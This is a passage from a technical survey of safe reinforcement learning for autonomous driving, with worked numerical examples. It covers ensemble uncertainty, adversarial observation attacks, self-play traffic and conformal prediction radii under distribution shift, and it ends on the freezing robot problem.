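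This balance is exact only if the penalty grows in proportion to the error. Hoel and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the square of the error up to an error of 10, and their rewards are 10 for crossing the intersection and −10 for a collision. If a final decision carries a 15% chance of collision, the 10% quantile of the return is −10, but the value that minimises their penalty is about −3.7. The learned value would therefore be too optimistic to serve as a lower bound, even with unlimited data.

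### Disagreement between networks

The return distribution describes chance variation in the training traffic, and can be badly wrong in traffic of another kind. Hoel and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of ten networks. Each stores any given experience with a probability of one half, so the networks learn from different data. The output of network k is

Z_{k,τ}(s, a) = f_{k,τ}(s, a) + β · p_{k,τ}(s, a),

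where training changes f, while p is a random network that stays fixed. In familiar situations, f learns to compensate for p and the ten outputs converge. In unfamiliar ones, nothing has corrected for p, so the outputs differ. The factor β controls how much. Each network learns by the update above, using its own estimates for the next state, and a randomly chosen network drives in each training episode.

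After training, the ensemble gives two variances for the action with the highest average return:

V_a = variance over τ of the networks' average Z_{k,τ}

V_e = variance over the networks of each one's expected return

V_a measures irreducible uncertainty and V_e measures reducible uncertainty. If V_a is below a limit σ_a² and V_e is below a limit σ_e², the car takes the action the ensemble chose. Otherwise, a backup policy stops the car before the intersection, or follows the ensemble's choice if it is too late to stop.

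"Reducible" here means reducible by more training, so uncertainty about hidden cars and other drivers' intentions goes into V_a, even though a few seconds of watching might resolve it.

The limits also do not correspond to a fixed tolerance δ, because the return depends not only on collisions but also on how long the crossing takes and on a penalty of 10 for coming too close to another car. If the return could only be 10 or −10, σ_a = 2 would allow a collision probability of about 1%.

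### Results at an intersection

Hoel and colleagues tested the method in a traffic simulator with a 12-metre truck that must cross a road with a partly blocked view. The truck starts 200 metres away at 15 m/s and chooses every second whether to stop, hold its speed or go. The crossing cars have target speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, may turn right or go straight, and never brake for the truck. Hoel and colleagues trained each method five times and tested every resulting policy on the same 1,000 runs.

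In sparse traffic, a network that maximised the expected return collided in 10.8% of runs and took 15.8 seconds to cross on average. One that maximised the average over the worst half of returns collided in 0.1% and took 24.0 seconds. Both networks estimated negative returns in the lowest quantiles, reflecting the risk, but their different objectives led to different behaviour. Rewards lose 5% of their value every second, so at the start of a run, crossing after 15.8 seconds is worth about 4.4 and crossing after 24 seconds about 2.9. Even after accounting for its collisions, the faster policy averages about 3.4, which is still higher than the slower policy's return.

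The table shows the results in dense traffic.

| Method | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Return distribution only | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Return distribution only, trained on the worst tenth of returns | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Ensemble only | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Both, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Both, σ_a = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Both, σ_a = 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
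| Both, σ_a = 1.5 and σ_e = 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

With σ_a at 1.5, setting a limit on disagreement between the networks removed the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds. Tightening σ_a to 1 instead also removed them but added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suspect that the networks still disagree about dangerous situations that came up only rarely in training. 1,000 runs without a collision exclude only collision rates above 0.3%, by the 3/n rule.

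They then raised the crossing cars' top speed in steps from 15 to 25 m/s, well beyond anything in training, and started the truck where it had a clear view. Without a limit on disagreement between the networks, collisions rose significantly. With a strict limit, collisions stayed close to zero, though the truck ran out of time more often. The limit worked only with enough networks and a large enough β, two settings that made little difference in normal traffic. A designer who tests only in familiar traffic could therefore miss that the ensemble is bad at detecting unfamiliar traffic.

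### Falling back on a baseline policy

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), uses an ensemble to choose between a learned policy and a baseline policy. Their method, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning, randomly draws several datasets from the original training data, each as large as the original but with some driving sequences repeated and others missing. It then trains one value network on each dataset.

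In a given state, every network scores the learned policy's action and the baseline's. The car takes the learned action only if its average score is at least as high as the baseline action's, the share of networks that score it higher exceeds a threshold set by hand, and the training data contain enough examples of the state. Suppose the learned policy would turn and the baseline would wait. Nine networks score turning at 6 and the tenth scores it at −5, while all ten score waiting at 4. Turning has the higher average, 4.9, but only 90% of the networks score it higher than waiting, so with a threshold of 95% the car waits.

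Requiring 95% of the networks to agree is equivalent to requiring the 5% quantile of the estimated advantage to be above zero. This quantile is a lower bound on how much more return the learned action gives than the baseline's. It doesn't bound the safety margin G, so if the baseline turns in front of cars that may accelerate, the method can do the same.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on an unprotected left turn, with policies trained on different amounts of data. They report that the combined policy beat the baseline even when the learned policy was poorly trained, and that it improved with more data. They describe this as a guarantee, but it holds only if the spread between the networks reflects their real errors.

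### When the networks agree and are wrong

Resampling cannot add events that the original data lack. Suppose one oncoming driver in 1,000 accelerates and the data contain 1,000 crossings. There is a 37% chance that none of the recorded drivers accelerates. In that case, no resampled dataset contains an accelerating driver either, so all the networks may agree that turning is safe. Requiring a minimum number of examples of the state does not help, because the data contain plenty of examples of this crossing and lack only the rare outcome.

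If the data do contain one such driver, about 37% of the resampled datasets leave that driver out. The networks may then disagree, and the method relies on this disagreement as a warning.

The ensemble also has to produce its warning before the ego vehicle pulls out. A car approaching at 23 m/s looks unusual from the start, but one that holds a normal speed and accelerates only after the ego vehicle pulls out does not. The networks' outputs can also agree when all of their inputs lack the same information, as in Haklidir's experiment, where cars were missing from the inputs. Hoel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a learned method can formally guarantee safety. They expect a real car to need a separate safety layer, which their ensemble could make less likely to intervene.

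### Predicting how soon a violation will happen

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested a network that predicts only safety violations, unlike a return, which mixes safety with speed and comfort. For each state, the network gives a probability distribution over the number of steps until the car collides or leaves the road, up to 60 steps ahead. The training labels come from the policy's own past driving. After each episode, the program works backwards to count the steps from each state to the next violation. The policy receives the predicted distribution as an extra input.

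They added these predictions to five safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained on 5,000 scenes and tested on 1,000 others from each of two collections of recorded traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. The simulated traffic reacted to the ego vehicle. The table gives the average safety cost per scene without and with the predictions, where a collision or leaving the road counts as 2.

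| Algorithm | Waymo data | nuPlan data |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

On the Waymo data, the cost fell by 24% to 39% for four algorithms and rose by 6% for TRPO-PID. On nuPlan, it fell for three algorithms and more than doubled for the other two. The lowest cost on the Waymo data, 1.15, was still about seven times the 0.16 from replaying the recorded human drivers. Lower cost sometimes came with less useful driving. For example, PPO-Lagrangian reached its destination in 66% of nuPlan scenes with the predictions and 72% without them.

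The predictions helped more clearly when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the distance sensor. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels without the predictions, but stayed below 3 at every level tested with them. The policy's actions also varied less between clean and noisy inputs when it had the predictions, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the lower cost to this.

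If the network also took the action as an input, a shield could use the predicted distribution to block any action with more than a 5% chance of a violation in the next 20 steps. In this study, the policy can ignore the predictions. Stating a failure probability would require both such a rule and evidence that the predicted probabilities match real frequencies.

### Attacks on what the car observes

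Designers can also make the training itself harder, so that the policy learns to cope with more kinds of danger. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with an attacker that alters the car's observations. The car's task is an unprotected left turn in simulated traffic. It observes its own speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles, and it controls its acceleration. At each step, the attack proceeds as follows:

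1. The attacker, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true observation o and chooses a target acceleration for the car.
2. A search of 50 small steps looks for an altered observation o′ that makes the car's policy choose nearly that acceleration. No entry in o′ may differ from o by more than ε.
3. The car acts on o′. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

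Many earlier attackers were trained to minimise the car's total reward, which they could do just by making the car slow down. Others considered only one step at a time. Fan and colleagues reward the attacker only for collisions, which lets it learn a series of small deceptions that lead to a crash several steps later.

The car learns to drive fast and avoid collisions while under attack, subject to two constraints. To keep the policy safe when nobody is attacking, its actions under the true observations must have a low expected collision cost according to the attacker's value estimates. To keep false observations from changing the car's behaviour much, its actions under o and o′ must be similar.

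Each cell in the table gives the share of successful turns in tests of 200 runs. DARRL is an earlier policy that also trained against an attacker.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| Soft actor-critic with a cost limit | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

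A limit on expected cost gave almost no protection against the larger attacks, because the policy had learned to stay within the limit when its observations were accurate. Fan and colleagues' policy did best at ε = 0.03 and 0.05. At 0.05, they report a 27.9% improvement relative to DARRL's success rate, which is a gain of 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.01, ordinary soft actor-critic did better.

Both adversarially trained policies succeeded more often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, even though an attacker with the larger limit can make every change available to one with the smaller limit. Unless the policies differed between the two levels, the attacker at 0.05 must have missed attacks that would have worked.

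This is a general weakness of testing against an attacker. A collision shows that the policy is vulnerable, but failing to find an attack does not show that none exists. The 12.8% collision rate at ε = 0.05 is therefore an estimate of how often this attacker succeeds, and the strongest possible attacker might succeed more often. A safety guarantee would need an upper bound on the collision rate under that strongest attacker.

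### Hostile traffic that leaves a way out

An attacker can also control another car. At the crossing, it could make the oncoming driver accelerate just as the ego vehicle enters the lane. If the ego vehicle crashes whatever it does, every action has the same poor result, so the policy cannot learn which is best. It may learn only to avoid crossings.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, June 2026) presents AlignADV, a method meant to generate only dangerous situations that the ego vehicle can escape. For scenes from the Waymo dataset, a traffic-forecasting network proposes several paths for one of the other cars. A rule-based expert then drives the ego vehicle in simulation against each path. The path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of the route.

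Mei and colleagues then form pairs of one solvable and one unsolvable path, and adjust the forecasting network with direct preference optimisation to make the solvable one more likely. This technique is best known from training language models on people's preferences. If the expert fails on every path, Mei and colleagues favour the paths on which it gets further before failing. During training, the generator searches for paths that are likely to cause a collision with the current policy.

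The method also selects the scenes from which the policy can learn most. Running the policy through every scene after each update would take too long, so another network predicts the policy's chance of success in each scene. Scenes with a low predicted chance come up more often in training. The network's inputs include a "behavioural fingerprint", which is the policy's actions in a fixed set of test states. They also include the policy's actions in states stored from earlier runs of the scene, and the value of those actions as estimated by the policy and by two expert policies.

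AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than baseline methods. Mei and colleagues also report fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and adversarial traffic.

Whether a scene counts as solvable depends on the expert, which knows the other cars' true future paths. It can brake for a driver who has not yet started to accelerate. A policy without that knowledge may be able to avoid the crash only by driving as if every driver might accelerate, so training on some "solvable" scenes may still make it too cautious. The rule-based expert may also fail in a scene that a better driver could solve, and AlignADV would then learn to avoid that scene.

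### Self-play with varied and careless drivers

Self-play can produce difficult traffic without an attacker. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe how GigaFlow, Apple's driving simulator, varies its drivers. One network with six million adjustable weights, half of them for choosing actions and half for estimating values, controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world. At the start of an episode, each road user receives its own random settings:

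- The weights in its reward vary, including those for avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights, staying in lane and driving smoothly. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.
- Lengths range from 0.8 to 7 metres and widths from 0.8 to 3 metres, so the same network has to drive everything from a pedestrian-sized road user to a large van.
- Acceleration, top speed and response to the controls vary too.
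- Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

These settings correspond to θ. Each driver knows its own settings but observes only the others' sizes, positions and motion, so the policy must handle drivers whose settings it does not know. Training excludes the careless drivers' own experience, so the policy learns to handle their mistakes without learning to make them.

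Because most driving is uneventful, GigaFlow also discards experiences in which the chosen action turned out about as well as expected. This removes roughly 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed.

The resulting policy beat the previous best on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recorded scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 runs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others came from simulated cars swerving into the ego vehicle or from runs that began with a collision already under way.

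In GigaFlow's own simulator, the policy drove for 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. This is nearly four times as far as human drivers in the United States go between police-reported crashes. But for this test Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances, and every road user was a copy of the same policy with settings that put safety first.

Each Waymax run lasts eight seconds, so 44,097 runs total 98 hours. Five avoidable collisions in that time amount to one per 20 hours, nearly 8,000 times the rate of one incident in 17.5 years. This is not a crash rate for ordinary driving either, because the Waymax scenes are short and include merges and unprotected turns. The difference shows how strongly the result depends on the traffic in the test.

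Waymax and nuPlan both use variants of the Intelligent Driver Model to control other cars. GigaFlow succeeded on both, but the self-play policies in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* failed to generalise to such traffic. GigaFlow trained for about ten times as many steps as the longest of those runs. The two studies do not establish whether the difference came from longer training, more varied drivers or something else.

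Human drivers differ even more from the training traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. One remedy is to add recorded human driving to the training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps without any human data reduced it to 5.8%, so in these tests adding maps prevented more collisions than adding human data.

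GigaFlow's policy has not driven a real car, and the simulator gives it the positions of nearby road users directly. Training does not explicitly model occlusion, although each driver observes only the 20 nearest road users. The policy could handle missing observations in the recorded benchmark scenes, but these tests do not measure how it would deal with a motorcycle hidden behind a truck.

Training on varied traffic makes a policy more robust, and tests with unfamiliar drivers can confirm this. But it does not provide a failure probability δ for real roads, because the designers choose how often each kind of driver appears in that traffic.

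## Calibrated prediction errors when other drivers react

Conformal prediction derives a failure probability from a forecasting model's past errors. It doesn't require a driver model or assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. But the next encounter has to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A car that changes how it drives can break this condition, because other drivers react to it.

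### From recorded errors to a safety radius

The basic method has five steps:

1. Record N encounters with other cars that the forecasting model did not see in training.
2. For each encounter, find the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any moment. This is the encounter's score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score with rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the radius q.
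5. When planning, keep the required distance plus q from every predicted position.

With N = 99 and δ = 0.05, the formula sets q to the 95th smallest score. If the next encounter comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it does not exceed q. Each score covers a whole path, so the 5% chance of exceeding q applies to the whole encounter and does not add up over time steps.

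At the crossing, the predicted gap is 12 metres, assuming the oncoming car holds its speed. Subtracting q gives a lower bound on the gap, which must be at least 5 metres for the ego vehicle to turn. The vehicle may turn if q is 6 metres, since the bound is then 6 metres, but must wait if q is 8 metres, since the bound falls to 4.

With only 18 encounters and δ = 0.05, the radius would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, so no finite radius exists. A tolerance of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 encounters. With exactly 9,999, q is the largest error in the collection, so one driver's unexpected U-turn could determine it.

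The choice of score also matters. In the crossing example, 60% of drivers brake and end up 16 metres short of where a constant-speed forecast puts them. Braking only widens the gap, but the score counts the 16 metres as an error, so the radius would be at least that large and the ego vehicle would never turn. A score that counts only errors toward the crossing point avoids this.

The 95% is an average over all the situations in the data. Suppose a tenth of the encounters take place outside a school. A radius that fails in 41% of those encounters and 1% of the others fails in 5% overall, which satisfies the guarantee.

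The guarantee is also an average over the data sets the designer might have collected. One in twenty sets of 99 encounters gives a radius that fails at least 9% of the time. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a stricter version that holds, with a stated confidence, for the data set actually collected.

### How the car's own driving changes the data

Suppose the designer records encounters while using a cautious policy that turns only when the oncoming car is far away. The other drivers hardly need to react, so their paths are easy to predict and the radius q is only 2 metres. This small radius lets a planner or a learned policy turn in much shorter gaps, where some drivers brake hard and others speed up to close the gap. The recorded encounters contain neither reaction, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

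Collecting new data does not solve the problem, because a new radius again changes how the car drives, and therefore how other drivers react. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes the same problem for robots among pedestrians and notes that one earlier method calibrated its radius on simulated people with no robot among them.

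In reinforcement learning, every policy update is a change of this kind, so a radius calibrated before training is based on how drivers react to a policy that the car no longer follows. Two papers from November 2025 propose fixes, both for planners.

### Enlarging the radius before each change

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit how much other people's paths can change when the car changes its plan. Let β be the furthest that another person's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's control inputs. If q is the radius calibrated under the present plan, the radius for the next plan must satisfy

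r_next ≥ q + β · (largest change in the control inputs).

The next plan depends on r_next, which in turn depends on the next plan. The car can try different radii until one satisfies the inequality. Alternatively, if the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius, a formula gives the answer directly. With κ = βL below 1 and a present radius r that is at least q, the new radius is

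r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

Suppose r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.25. The radius then shrinks by 0.8 metres, to 1.2 metres. This change can increase the errors by at most 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2 metres, and the new radius exceeds q by that amount. If q is larger than r, a similar formula enlarges the radius.

The method needs an initial radius that is already safe, which the designer can usually get by choosing a very large one. It also needs known limits on how strongly the car and the people around it respond to changes. It covers open-loop plans, in which the car fixes its control inputs in advance, without adjusting them to what others do.

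The limits on how people respond are the hardest to justify. If a driver gives way when the ego vehicle pulls out now, but not when it pulls out a moment later, a tiny change in the plan causes a large change in the driver's path. At the crossing, braking instead of holding speed makes a difference of 16 metres after four seconds, which is too large for any moderate β to cover when the plan has barely changed.

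Even for gradual reactions, the calculated β grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose the car controls its speed directly, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and a pedestrian's speed changes by at most 1 m/s for every metre of change in the distance to the car. Then β is about 1.6 metres per m/s for a one-second plan and about 580 for a five-second plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating β from data, although this reduces confidence.

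The method was tested on a simulated car and a pedestrian who shies away from it, a reaction deliberately left out of the forecast. The tolerance was 10%, and the car drove each plan 1,000 times before the next update. The radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 metres and the car's plans improved, while at least the target 90% of pedestrian paths stayed inside the radius.

When the car used each newly calibrated radius q without enlarging it, almost no pedestrian paths stayed inside the radius in the early rounds. The share of paths inside recovered once the radius had settled. Two methods that calibrated only once also ended with almost no paths inside a radius of about 0.54 metres, although their plans scored better on the planning objective. A path can leave the radius without a collision, especially here, because the pedestrian moves away from the car.

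In a second test, a drone flew among five others. A policy trained by reinforcement learning proposed its actions, and a safety filter kept the drone outside the radius around the other drones' predicted paths. The policy stayed fixed, and only the radius changed between rounds. As the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, the drone's total reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

None of the methods had a collision in this test, so the test does not show that the enlarged radius prevents collisions. The other drones had trained together to avoid each other and reacted little to the changes. The radius settled with κ = 0.6, but the proof that it must settle covers only values of κ below one third. The safety guarantee does not depend on the radius settling.

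The number of runs needed is a bigger obstacle for driving. To make the guarantee hold for the data actually collected, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace δ with the stricter value

δ − √( ln(1/c) / 2n ),

where n is the number of runs and c the accepted chance that the data mislead. With δ = 10%, n = 1,000 and c = 5%, this gives 6.1%, so the radius is the 939th smallest score instead of roughly the 900th. With δ = 0.0001, the result is positive only above about 150 million runs, and the car would need that many before every update. The formula that Binny and Dixit use would reduce this to about 30,000. With c = 5%, a learner that recalibrated 1,000 times would also have to expect up to 50 radii that are too small.

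*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to controllers that react to the current state. Its calibrated margin covers errors in the model of the system's own motion, not errors in forecasts of other drivers.

They show that a margin calibrated under another policy can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. In their example, a quantity must stay above zero. The model predicts that a positive command raises it, but in reality it lowers it. The policy that collected the data gave only negative commands, and every run was safe. A controller that uses the resulting margin gives a strong positive command when the quantity gets close to zero, which pushes the quantity below zero. A larger margin would only make the command stronger.

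### Recalibrating until the traffic settles

Binny and Dixit do not limit how much other drivers can react. Their method starts with a radius of zero, runs a few hundred simulated encounters, calculates a new radius from the prediction errors, and repeats until the radius hardly changes. To avoid sudden jumps, it moves the radius only 80% or 90% of the way to the new value each time.

The process settles if each change causes a smaller one in the next round. Let L_MPC be the most that the distribution of everyone's paths can shift when the radius changes by one unit, and L_CP the most that the calibrated radius can change when that distribution shifts by one unit. The condition is

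L_MPC · L_CP < 1.

If the product is 0.5 and the car adopts each new value in full, a radius that starts 2 metres from its final value is within 1 metre of it after one round and within about 13 centimetres after four.

Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but a radius based on ranks can jump. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 12 metres for drivers who accelerate and exact for all others. With δ = 5% and plenty of data, the radius is zero if 4.9% of drivers accelerate and 12 metres if 5.1% do. This shift is only 0.024 metres in the theorem's distance measure (the average distance the errors move), so L_CP is at least 500. Near such a threshold, the radius could switch back and forth indefinitely.

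They tested the method on simulated vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle used a radius, and δ was 15%. With three, all three used one, and δ was 10%. The single calibration used 1,000 encounters, while the repeated ones used 250 in each of four rounds. Each cell gives the collision rate, the share of runs in which the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision, and the share of positions that fell outside the radius.

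| Method | Two vehicles | Three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No radius | 43.0%, 57.0%, – | 35.2%, 24.5%, – |
| Calibrated once | 0.0%, 90.5%, 0.3% | 2.3%, 88.5%, 40.4% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5%, 96.5%, 12.4% | 1.0%, 87.5%, 11.0% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, forecasts retrained | 1.5%, 97.0%, 4.1% | 0.0%, 97.0%, 7.1% |

A single calibration gave a radius that was much too large with two vehicles, and the ego vehicle sometimes came to a standstill. With three vehicles, the radius was much too small, and positions fell outside it four times as often as intended.

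Binny and Dixit report that the success rate improved by up to 9.6%. This matches the relative increase with three vehicles, from 88.5% to 97.0%, which is 8.5 percentage points. With two vehicles, the success rate also rose, but one to three collisions occurred in 200 runs instead of none, a difference too small to show which method is safer.

The three-vehicle test also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. Without retraining, the radius met the criterion after four rounds but started to change again when Binny and Dixit let the process continue. A radius that stops changing for one round may therefore not have settled.

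The guarantee applies only to the final, settled state. In the first round the car has no safety radius, and without one it collided in 43% of runs in the two-vehicle test. The early rounds must therefore take place in a simulator, and the final radius is valid on the road only if real drivers react as the simulated ones do. The enlarged radius comes with a guarantee for every round, but only if β is known. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses sensitivity limits, to obtain a guarantee after each update in a team of robots.

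### Changes in the surroundings

Other drivers also behave differently in dense traffic or poor visibility, whatever the ego vehicle does. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) adjust the radius to a quantity that the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a network that generates artificial data, to produce typical prediction errors for any value of that quantity. The car measures the current value, uses the model to generate several hundred errors, and calculates a radius from them. It then adds a margin for the difference between the generated errors and real ones.

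The experiments used a simulated two-lane corridor with two oncoming or parallel road users and a tolerance of 10%. The observed quantity was the other road users' sideways speed. The diffusion model was trained on five of ten environments. With the added margin, the prediction regions met the 90% target in all ten, and the car had almost no safety violations. Using the generated errors without the margin still led to violations when the car planned its whole path at the start.

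When a planner was calibrated in a single environment, its radius often failed, but replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions this would have caused. A planner can therefore have a low collision rate even when its radius is no longer valid.

To set the margin, the designer needs some real data from the new environment or similar ones. The method is also slow. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors increases the time per decision from 0.04 seconds to up to 0.5 seconds, while each simulation step is 0.125 seconds. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the ego vehicle to future work.

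### Calibration inside reinforcement learning

None of these methods updates a learned policy. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, use conformal radii during training, for a robot that has to cross a crowd of 20 people. Their radius follows the errors as they occur:

r ← r + step · (miss − δ),

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded r and 0 otherwise. With δ = 10% and a step of 10 centimetres, each miss enlarges the radius by 9 centimetres and each correct prediction shrinks it by 1. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses. The robot runs several such estimates with different step sizes and favours those that have worked best.

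The policy receives the radii as part of its input. Training also limits the robot's expected total intrusion into the circles around people's current and predicted positions. This gives the learner feedback long before a collision, so it doesn't have to rely on collisions, which are rare. Each table cell gives the success rate, the collision rate and the average time to reach the goal. In the harder test, one person in five could move at up to 2 m/s.

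| Training | Usual crowd | With fast walkers |
|---|---|---|
| No radii | 92.7%, 7.3%, 12.9 s | 74.2%, 25.8%, 13.3 s |
| Radii as input | 94.1%, 5.9%, 13.4 s | 77.0%, 23.0%, 14.1 s |
| Radii as input and a limit on intrusion | 96.9%, 2.9%, 17.5 s | 87.2%, 12.8%, 18.3 s |

The limit on intrusion prevented more collisions than the extra input did. The radii grew when the crowd contained fast walkers, but the collision rate was still more than four times as high as in the usual crowd.

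A radius that adapts in this way does not require the data distribution to stay fixed, so it can adjust to both a changing policy and the reactions to it. But it controls only the long-run share of misses. The limit on intrusion is also an average, so the method does not state the probability that the policy will get through a particular crowd safely. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses adaptive radii to constrain the agent's actions while it learns, and tests them in simulation.

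Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calibrate how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They cap the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking an action to the safe policy's. Suppose that at one crossing the safe policy turns in 10% of cases and the new one in 60%. A cap of 3 reduces the 60% to 30% and leaves the new policy's 40% for waiting unchanged. When these two figures are rescaled to add up to 100%, the car turns in 43% of cases.

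The method chooses the cap by starting with a low value and raising it step by step. At each value, it estimates the risk from the safe policy's records, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. It stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for the next, unseen case, exceeds δ. The expected risk then stays below δ, apart from a term that depends on how much a single record can change the cap.

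An advantage for driving is that the records show how other drivers reacted to each action. If the safe policy sometimes turned in short gaps, the data include what oncoming drivers did. The method does not need a β. But it assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same, while a car's action at one moment changes the situation at the next. Treating a whole manoeuvre as one action would avoid this problem, but then the ratios for the individual actions multiply. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 28 successive actions, the ratio for the whole turn is about 165, and a few records dominate the estimate. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, choosing training data and designing molecular sequences, but not on driving.

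A simpler option is to finish training first, then freeze the policy, fix a radius r for its safety filter, and record new encounters with both in place. If the radius calculated from these encounters is no larger than r, then r is valid for this policy, with a confidence that depends on the amount of data. This requires no limit on how strongly drivers react, because the data already contain their reactions. But if the designer tried many values of r on small data sets, one would eventually pass by luck.

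Hu (2026), in *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, also freezes the learned policy but keeps adjusting the filter. The policy flies a drone through a simulated crowd. A filter that assumed the worst about every obstacle removed all 39 collisions, but the share of completed flights fell from 95.5% to 83.1%. Hu instead calibrates a limit on the obstacles' acceleration during the flight, with separate values for slow and fast obstacles. This filter recovered most of the lost flights and had no collisions in any test. As with Yao and colleagues, the proof covers only the long-run share of misses.

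The filter's acceleration limit has to hold only until the drone reaches a safe state. Hu calls this period the exposure window. If obstacles avoid a drone that has stopped, the window is about 1.2 seconds, and an acceleration of 1 m/s² can move an obstacle 0.7 metres from its predicted position in that time. A car that stops in an oncoming lane is not safe, so its window lasts until it has left the lane. At the crossing, this takes 4 seconds, and the same acceleration can cause a prediction error of up to 8 metres. This leaves only 4 metres of the predicted 12-metre gap, so the ego vehicle must wait. If calibration lowered the limit to 0.8 m/s², 5.6 metres would remain and the ego vehicle could turn.

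## The cost of caution and the choice of risk tolerance

The more kinds of behaviour the ego vehicle allows for, the longer the gap it needs, and the longer it has to wait for one. Suppose it takes 4 seconds to clear the crossing and must leave at least 5 metres, while oncoming cars drive at 12 m/s. If every driver holds speed, a gap of T = 4.4 seconds between cars is enough. If any driver might accelerate at 4 m/s², T rises to 7.1 seconds. When q cars arrive per second, at random, the average wait for a gap of length T is

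(e^(qT) − 1)/q − T.

With one car every 3 seconds, this gives a wait of about 6 seconds for the shorter gap and 22 for the longer one. A second oncoming lane with just as much traffic doubles q, and the waits become 23 and 160 seconds.

Caution sometimes reduces performance less than this. In the intersection test by Leurent and colleagues, robust planning lowered the average return of 7.4 by only 0.3 points. But at Wang and colleagues' hidden crossing, worst-case braking doubled the travel time compared with a limit on the safety probability.

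### The freezing robot problem

In the extreme case, no gap is long enough. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

One cause is that forecasts widen with time. If another car's acceleration is uncertain by 1 m/s² in either direction, its position is uncertain by half a metre after one second, 8 metres after four and 32 metres after eight. With several cars, the regions they might occupy soon cover the whole road. Many researchers have therefore tried to narrow the forecasts, with better models of individual motion or an upper limit on the uncertainty.

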